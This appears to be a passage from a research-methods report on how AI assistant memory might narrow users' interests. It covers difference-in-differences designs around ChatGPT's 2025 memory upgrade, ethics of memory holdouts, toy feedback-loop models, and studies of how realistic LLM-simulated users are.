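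Access to the tool made petitions more alike. The average similarity between two petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.056, or 23% of its earlier level of 0.240. The estimated weekly effect rose to about 0.05 and stayed there, which suggests a one-time increase rather than a feedback loop. Petitions also became longer, but they were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

This is an intention-to-treat effect, because the researchers knew who had access but not who used the tool. They estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions from people with access. The result is also about homogenization and doesn't show whether any one writer took up fewer causes.

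The main comparison relies on one control country, Australia. The eleven weeks began on 2 October 2023, and within two weeks war had broken out in Gaza and Australians had voted in a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. Either event could have changed what people petitioned about in some countries more than in others. Adding New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results, which makes it less likely that events in Australia alone explain the findings.

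The small number of regions also limits precision. If changes in entropy have a correlation of just 0.01 between users in the same country, then 2,000 users from that country provide about as much information as 95 independent users. Change.org may have better data from the 26 weeks of A/B tests it ran before the full launch, in which different users saw different versions of the site. Corpus and colleagues excluded this period because they didn't know which users had the tool.

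#### When two-way fixed effects mislead

Analysts often study staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each user and each month its own intercept and estimates a single effect for having the feature. The regression works well if that effect is the same for all users and months, but it can fail badly if the effect grows over time.

Suppose entropy would have stayed at 2.5 bits in two equally large regions without memory. Memory lowers entropy by 0.1 bits in the first quarter of use and 0.3 bits in the second. Region A gets memory in the second quarter of the year and region B in the third.

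| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Region B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Memory narrowed users' topics in both regions, yet the regression estimates its effect as exactly zero. When A gets memory, its entropy falls by 0.1 bits relative to B's. When B gets memory, its entropy also falls by 0.1 bits, but A's falls by another 0.2 because the effect is still growing there, so B's entropy rises by 0.1 bits relative to A's. The regression averages the two comparisons. If the total effect in the second quarter of use were 0.4 bits instead of 0.3, the regression would estimate that memory broadened users' topics by 0.05 bits.

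Newer group-time estimators avoid this by using only regions still waiting for the feature as controls. They estimate the effect separately for each launch date and each later period, then average the results. In the example, they would correctly estimate −0.1 for region A in the second quarter, but they could not estimate an effect for the third, when no region is still waiting. Measuring an effect that builds up over six months therefore requires some region to wait at least that long.

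Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had such a group in *When Less Is More*, a study of a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100, but the memo was vague, so branches adopted the change at different times. Nineteen did so immediately, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. The researchers used two-way fixed effects and an event study. Effects that grow over time can bias such estimates, and the branches that never switched reduce that bias.

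The lower target reduced queries by 30%, and about 90% of the decline came from queries that were repeated or unrelated to work. Employees had apparently been padding their query counts. A researcher measuring topic entropy at this company could have mistaken the end of the padding for a change in interests.

Each branch's managers decided how to interpret the memo, so the timing of the change was not random. But Gong and colleagues could verify when it reached employees, because monthly totals clustered near 200 before a branch switched and near 100 afterwards. A similar check for a memory rollout would be whether personalized answers become more common on the official launch date.

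### ChatGPT's April 2025 memory upgrade

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from saved memories to all past conversations. Users received the upgrade at different times, so it is a good candidate for a difference-in-differences study.

| Date | Plans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2025 | Plus and Pro, outside the excluded countries | ChatGPT draws on all past conversations |
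| "In a few weeks", as announced in April | Team, Enterprise and Edu | The same upgrade |
| From 3 June 2025 | Free | A lighter version that draws on recent conversations |

The dates and plans come from OpenAI's announcement, which does not name the excluded countries or say when they got the upgrade. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) and Maginative's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember Your Past Conversations* both list the excluded countries as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). TechRadar reports that Pro users got the upgrade before Plus users, while Maginative reports that both groups got it at the same time. An analyst would need to get the actual upgrade date for each account from OpenAI.

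The best comparison is between subscribers in the United States and subscribers in Europe. The donated ChatGPT histories suit it because half the donors lived in the United States and the rest in European countries on the excluded list. The histories were also long enough to cover the upgrade for many donors. Again assuming a standard deviation of 0.6, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be about 0.19 bits if all 300 donors had been Plus or Pro subscribers. If only a third had been, it would be about 0.34 bits, or a loss of a fifth of a user's effective topics.

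Tax season could distort the comparison, because the upgrade came five days before the American filing deadline, when tax questions surge in the United States but not in Europe. Users in both places could already have saved memories, so the study would measure the effect of adding past conversations, not of memory as a whole. People may also have subscribed to get the upgrade, so the analyst should group users by the plan they had before 10 April. Users who had already opted out of memory did not get the upgrade by default, but they should stay in the analysis to keep it intention-to-treat.

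Comparing paying users with free users in the same country would avoid the tax problem if both groups ask about tax equally often. But subscribers probably use ChatGPT for different purposes, and any new model that reached them first would affect only their results. A triple difference combines the two comparisons. It subtracts the change among American free users from the change among American subscribers, then subtracts the same difference for Europe. This removes the effect of tax season if it changes the topics of paying and free users by the same amount, and removes differences between the plans that are the same worldwide.

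This design could cover at most the 54 days from 10 April to 3 June, when free users began to get their own version. The period would be shorter if European subscribers got the upgrade sooner. At the donors' average of 20 conversations a month, 54 days is about 36 conversations per person. The design could detect a large, immediate effect on topics, but would probably miss a feedback loop that takes six months to develop.

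### Consent and the cost of going without

Withholding memory deprives people of a feature they may find useful. A user with a nut allergy who expects the assistant to remember it could receive a dangerous recipe. People in a holdout therefore need to know that the assistant's memory is off, even though knowing this may change what they write. A company could tell all new users that features vary between accounts, show the memory setting clearly, and let anyone with a pressing need leave the holdout. The analyst would still count those who leave as part of their assigned group.

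Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree in advance to accept either condition. This makes consent clearer, but people willing to go six months without memory may not be typical of those who rely on it.

An experiment can withhold memory from fewer people if its groups are unequal. When the memory group is very large, a holdout of about 283 people gives the same power as two groups of 565 each. Randomizing the order of a planned rollout also helps because everyone eventually gets the feature, but this only works if the last group waits for months.

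A company could instead leave memory available to everyone and send a random group of users a message encouraging them to turn it off. Nobody would lose the feature against their will, but most people would ignore the message. If only 10% of recipients turned memory off because of it, detecting an effect of 0.1 bits on those people would take 100 times as many users as it would if every recipient complied, or about 56,500 per group.

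Sumida and colleagues found that replacing full memory with a short summary of past conversations made almost no difference to satisfaction. This suggests that an experiment could give one group the summary and the other full memory with little loss of satisfaction. But this experiment would measure only the effect of the additional memory, and the summary alone might narrow a user's topics, for example by mentioning photography in every conversation.

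Researchers would also have to decide whether to build profiles for the holdout without using them. These profiles would let them measure profile dependence there too. But someone whose memory feature is switched off would reasonably assume that the company isn't compiling a profile of her, so this would need separate consent.

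## Simulated users in a closed loop

Researchers can also study memory without withholding it from anyone, by replacing the people in an experiment with simulated users. A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a user with given interests. In a closed loop, the assistant's answers can change what the simulated user asks next, and the new questions change what memory stores. Researchers can run hundreds of conversations this way without waiting for months. They also know each user's interests exactly, because they chose them. But they must also choose how those interests change, and that choice can determine the result.

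### A testbed with known interests

A basic testbed could work like this:

1. Give the simulated user interests with exact shares, such as 60% photography and 40% cooking, and hide them from the assistant.
2. Have a program draw a topic at random from these shares, and have the simulated user write a question about it.
3. Let the assistant answer with memory on, and let the simulated user reply or take up a suggestion.
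4. Let memory update from the conversation.
5. Change the user's interests by a fixed rule, such as a small increase for any topic she took up at the assistant's suggestion.
6. Repeat for several hundred conversations, saving the interests and the stored profile each time.
7. Start again with the same user and the same random draws, but with memory off.

Because researchers know a simulated user's interests, they can test a measure against them before using it on real histories, where the correct result is unknown. The table shows the results a sound measure should give for three kinds of simulated user.

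| Simulated user | With memory on | With memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Has fixed interests and ignores suggestions | No narrowing | No narrowing |
| Loses interests on a fixed schedule and ignores suggestions | Narrowing | The same narrowing |
| Changes interests only by following suggestions that memory skews | Narrowing | Little or none |

A measure gives false alarms if it detects narrowing in the simulated user whose interests are fixed. When a simulated user is programmed to drop interests on a schedule, an analysis that attributes those losses to the assistant's memory misclassifies user-driven narrowing as system-driven.

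The stored profile might also become more lopsided while the user stays the same. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) studies how old information gets retrieved more often when software processes it repeatedly, without any new evidence. It compares storing information once, retrieving it repeatedly, and retrieving it and writing the results back into memory. A testbed could include a similar run in which the assistant reads the profile but adds nothing to it. If narrowing appeared only when the assistant could write to the profile, the profile's growth would be part of the cause.

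### A toy model of the loop

Suppose a user asks about only two topics, and a share p of her questions concerns topic A. In each round she follows the assistant's suggestion with probability f and otherwise chooses for herself. If a share g(p) of the suggestions concerns topic A, her new share is

(1 − f)p + f·g(p)

A reasonable starting value for f is 0.18, the share of turns in which donors of ChatGPT histories followed a suggestion, although not every followed suggestion changes the topic. Suppose also that the assistant exaggerates the user's preference:

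g(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If her share of topic A starts at 0.6, 69% of the suggestions concern topic A, and her share rises to 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.69 = 0.617. The assistant then exaggerates this higher share in its next suggestions. Her share reaches 0.84 after ten rounds and 0.97 after 20, by which point her effective number of topics has fallen from 1.96 to 1.14.

This calculation assumes that whatever she did in one round becomes her interest in the next. If her own choices instead always follow a fixed interest of 0.6, the formula becomes (1 − f) × 0.6 + f·g(p), and the share settles near 0.624. The table shows two more cases.

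| User's own choices | Assistant's suggestions | Share of topic A in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Match her latest share | Exaggerate it | Approaches 1 |
| Move 15% of the way back to 0.6 each round | Exaggerate it | About 0.80 |
| Stay at 0.6 | Exaggerate her latest share | 0.624 |
| Match her latest share | Match it too, so g(p) = p | Stays at 0.6 |

The same assistant therefore causes almost total narrowing or almost none, depending on how strongly the user returns to her old interests. Similarly, opinions in the mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* converge only if people and the AI trust each other enough. A simulation that uses a single update rule shows only what follows from that rule, so researchers should try several.

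Studies with simulated users should include a run in which the users' interests stay fixed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) simulates a debate about AI regulation among 100 artificial people whose positions never change, so any difference in the outcome must come from whom they meet and what they see. The paper also varies five design choices, including how many posts each person sees and how much each remembers, to check whether these choices alter the result.

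The user's interests can also shift in the run without memory. An assistant with no profile might suggest both topics equally often, which would move the user from 0.60 down to 0.51 over ten rounds if her interests follow her behaviour. The gap between the runs would then be 0.32, of which 0.24 would come from narrowing with memory on and the rest from broadening with memory off. A study should therefore report how far each run moved from its starting point.

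The toy model can also show how much data a measure needs. Suppose topic A's share rises from 0.60 in the first window to 0.84 after ten rounds. A test at the 5% level would detect this change only about 40% of the time with 20 independent conversations in each window, and about 97% of the time with 100. Detecting the small shift from 0.60 to 0.624 with 80% power would take about 6,500 conversations per window, far more than most people ever have.

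### A loop of shoppers and recommenders

Recommender researchers have already run large closed-loop simulations. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys. A language model wrote each shopper's starting profile from a real person's Amazon history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every shopper five products, each shopper picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the picks. Every five cycles, the language model revised the shoppers' profiles to reflect their picks.

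The study compared two traditional recommenders, which score each product separately, with two generative ones, which produce a product's code one part at a time. The entropy of the product categories shown to each shopper fell in most cases, and early on it fell most sharply with the traditional recommenders. Every list had five products, so heavier use could not have distorted the trend.

The next table shows the average overlap between two shoppers' final lists. The overlap is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

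| Recommender | Office products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally cause less narrowing in what each user sees and make users similar to one another more slowly. The results for office products fit this conclusion well. But for toys, OneRec's lists ended with the most overlap, although that overlap started at about 0.048 and changed little overall.

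Generative recommenders give each product a code. The first part stands for a broad group of products, and later parts make finer distinctions. For office products, the entropy of the first part fell by 54% with TIGER, while that of the last part fell by only 13%. The ten most common broad groups grew from 27% to 87% of recommendations. The shoppers saw fewer broad groups but kept much of the variety within them, like Omar, who gave up most of his baking while exploring six kinds of programming.

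The simulation cannot show how much of the narrowing came from the recommenders, because the shoppers' profiles changed at the same time and the study reports no run with frozen profiles. Each shopper also had to pick one of five products in every cycle and could not search for others or leave. The researchers ran each combination only once and did not calibrate the shoppers against real behaviour. They advise against treating the amount of narrowing as an estimate for real people, so the comparison between recommenders is more useful than any single figure.

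### Measuring how easily a user can leave

A feed might be narrow because the system confines its users or because they like narrow feeds. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to separate these explanations by simulating the same 200 users twice. In one run, they prompt the simulated users to broaden their horizons and watch some films outside their tastes. In the other, they prompt them to rely heavily on the recommender. Each run lasts eight rounds, and the researchers retrain the recommender in every round.

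In each round, they divide the number of categories shown to the users who explore by the number shown to the same users when they do not. The average of these ratios is the Bubble Escape Potential:

BEP = average over rounds of (Σ D_explore / Σ D_rely)

D is the number of distinct categories in one user's recommendations. If exploring makes no difference, the score is 1. A lower score is supposed to mean that the bubble is harder to leave.

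More accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. On MovieLens data, TiCoSeRec, an accurate recommender that relies on the order of a user's choices, scored 1.24, while a recommender that picked films at random scored 1.35. With weaker instructions to explore or rely on the system, the scores fell to 1.05 and 1.20.

The random recommender ignores what users do, so exploring should make no difference and its score should be 1. The score differs from 1 probably because the researchers also set the exploring users' activity to the highest level, so those users looked at more pages and saw more categories. Much of every score may therefore reflect how much users looked at, which is the volume problem again. Giving both groups lists of the same length would fix this.

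Because BEP is a ratio, it can also fall, suggesting a worse bubble, when everyone sees more categories. If exploring users see 12 categories and the others see eight, BEP is 1.5. If random additions give everyone three more categories, BEP falls to 15/11, or 1.36. This may explain the study's surprising result that replacing 30% of the recommendations with random items lowered the score. Measuring the difference between the groups would avoid this problem, since the difference in the example stays at four categories.

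The exploring users explore from the first round, so the study does not test whether someone can leave a bubble that has already formed. To test that, researchers would have to let a narrow profile build up and then change the user's behaviour, as the YouTube experiment did when it switched far-right accounts to moderate videos.

### When the system converses

A recommender chooses from a fixed catalogue, and the simulated shoppers could react only to what it showed them. An assistant's user can change the topic at any time, so BEP for topics would mostly reflect the instruction to explore. Leaving a set of viewpoints is harder because the user may not know which others the assistant has left out.

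*When the Loop Closes* (2026) argues that the filter bubble works differently in conversation because the model elaborates on the user's existing ideas instead of selecting items for them. The paper is a case study, so it illustrates this possibility but doesn't show how common it is. To detect such elaboration, a testbed should label the positions and reasons in each answer as well as its topic. The simulated user should also be able to disagree sometimes, because a user who accepts every elaboration would make the loop look stronger than it is.

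A version of BEP for assistants could extend the earlier idea of building a profile around one subject, switching to others and repeating the same probe questions. At the switch, the researchers would copy the account. The simulated user would explore other subjects in one copy and keep following the assistant's suggestions in the other. If the assistant's answers in the exploring copy returned to the old subject far more often than they did for the same user with memory off, memory would be making it harder for the user to leave that subject.

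### Testbeds for assistants with memory

*From Recall to Forgetting* presents Memora, a benchmark with simulated histories of up to three months. The simulated users are ten invented professionals, such as researchers and designers, with preferences, activities and long-term goals. A simulator sets when each fact appears, changes or becomes invalid, and language models then write the conversations. Three models check that each conversation contains the intended fact and no extra ones, and people check a 5% sample.

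The three-month version averages 1,991 sessions per person, or about 22 a day. The donors of ChatGPT histories had roughly 22 a month, so a researcher would have to reduce the number of sessions before using the data to imitate an ordinary user. Of the changes to memory, 63% add information, 18% update it and 19% delete it. For example, when a user grows bored of Christopher Nolan's films, a good assistant should recommend something else.

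Memora scores the answers by subtracting a penalty for outdated memories:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required current facts that an answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. If an answer includes three of four current facts and leaves out one of two outdated ones, it scores 0.75 − (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.58. The four language models and six memory systems tested often reused invalid memories, so a user who had lost interest in a topic could keep getting suggestions about it.

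But the loop in Memora is open, because every memory system receives the same finished conversations and its answers cannot change what the user asks next. This makes Memora a good model for simulating scheduled losses of interest. A researcher could script a drop from eight topics to four, then check whether topic entropy detects the drop and whether memory keeps the abandoned topics in the answers.

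*AMemGym* (2026) comes closer to a closed loop because the simulated user replies to the assistant under test. The user has a hidden state, and its prompt restricts which facts it may reveal, forbids it to end the conversation, and tells it to consider asking about related topics. These instructions suit a test of memory, but they would distort a study of narrowing by keeping the user close to the current subject.

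*MemAudit* (2026) tests whether an assistant's memory can recover a hidden user state. Its prompt tries to prevent the politeness typical of language models by telling the simulated user to show impatience and confusion, and to treat satisfaction as a last resort. This could make the simulated user unrealistically dissatisfied instead, so researchers would need to compare how much dissatisfaction it shows with how much real users show.

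All three were built to test memory, not the range of a user's later questions. The simulated users in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* talked with the same assistant repeatedly, but that study measured response quality and disclosure. A researcher could combine Memora's record of every memory state with *AMemGym*'s live replies and add the topic draws and interest updates described above.

### How real simulated users are

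Simulated users tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who acted as customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave complete information too early and seldom objected to the assistant's mistakes. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. The people also followed scripts, so the gap could be different for users pursuing their own interests.

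In a narrowing study, an agreeable simulated user would probably follow too many suggestions. In the toy model where the user's own choices stay at 0.6, doubling f from 0.18 to 0.36 raises the long-run share from 0.624 to about 0.68. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated assistants' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so a single correction for agreeableness would not be enough.

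Simulated users are also too alike, and they behave differently from real users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users and sorted the behaviour of real and simulated users into 500 clusters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two groups of real users with similar coding goals was 0.028. For the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the divergence from real users was 0.246, almost nine times as large. The gap was larger for writing tasks. Most simulators behaved much like one another, so running the same study with two of them may add little variety.

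Realistic wording is not enough, because a simulated user can sound human but ask for clarification, object or change direction at the wrong times. In *MemoryBench* (2025), human annotators found it difficult to tell simulated feedback from human feedback. But when Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of conversations instead of descriptions of users' behaviour, all their simulators looked misleadingly close to real people.

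#### The right level and the wrong effect

A simulator could match how often real users do something overall and still respond wrongly when the assistant changes. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's position. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user running on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

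GPT-6 Luna's pushback seemed to depend on whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 16% of the time after endorsements that a judge model considered correct and 58% of the time after those the judge considered incorrect. It sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. An echo-chamber study with this simulator could underestimate the danger, since the simulated user would correct false beliefs that a real user might keep. Showing the simulator examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users but did not make it more sensitive to challenges.

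Huang also found that the simulators never changed the topic in their next message, whereas real users did 6% to 10% of the time. The prompt probably caused this. This behavior would be a serious error in a narrowing study, because a simulated user who never changes topic will look narrow whatever the assistant does. A program could draw the topic of each conversation, which would avoid part of the problem, but the study would also need to let the simulator change topic within a conversation.

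#### The model playing the user

The effect of an assistant's memory can appear to vary with the simulator. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran short simulated conversations in which the assistant either had or lacked five facts about the user. They measured how often the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind, such as by asking what it thought.

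| Model playing the user | Change when the assistant had memory |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +9.2 percentage points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1.0 |
| OSim-8B | 0.0 |

A researcher who used only GPT-6.1 Sol would report a clear effect of memory, while one who used only OSim-8B would report none. Part of the effect came from the setup. The researchers had not told the simulated users that the assistant knew these facts, so users running on the two GPT models often asked how it knew them. A simulated user in a long-term testbed needs a record of what it has already told the assistant, so that it doesn't question what the assistant remembers. Yan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each user model. Their conversations had at most ten exchanges, so they provide little evidence about effects that build up over months.

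Simulation can even reverse the direction of an effect. In a known human experiment, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over their information, but some simulated versions in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) showed the opposite. The paper considers simulations useful for generating hypotheses but not reliable for estimating effect sizes. This warning applies directly to assistant memory, since control over a stored profile might change what users tell the assistant.

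### Calibrating against real histories

Researchers can calibrate a testbed by dividing each real history in two. They use the earlier half to set the simulated user's interests, number of conversations and rate of following suggestions. They then simulate the later half and compare it with the real one on topic entropy, turnover, return rate and topic changes within conversations. As in the study by Mehri and colleagues, the difference between two groups of real users shows how close a good simulation could come. Researchers can use WildChat, which had no memory, to calibrate runs without memory, and donated ChatGPT histories for runs with memory.

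A mixture of simulators may capture behaviour that a single simulator misses. Mehri and colleagues found that combining two simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely than using either alone. Researchers should still report the results for each simulator separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in the combined results.

A simulator that matches real histories may still respond incorrectly to memory, so it should also reproduce the result of a real experiment that the researchers did not use to build it. The Agnes AI experiment would be a good test, since a warm persona led real users to send 24.2% more messages. If simulated users given the same two personas did not also send more messages to the warm one, researchers would have little reason to trust how they respond to memory.

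The rule for updating interests is the hardest part to calibrate. As in the card-deck example, different rules can produce identical histories, so even a perfect match to real data would not identify the right one. A memory holdout could rule some of them out. Researchers could use the simulation to choose the holdout's length and number of users, run the holdout, and discard every update rule that fails to predict the difference between the groups. They could then test the remaining rules by switching memory off for half of the memory group and checking whether each rule predicts which dropped topics return.
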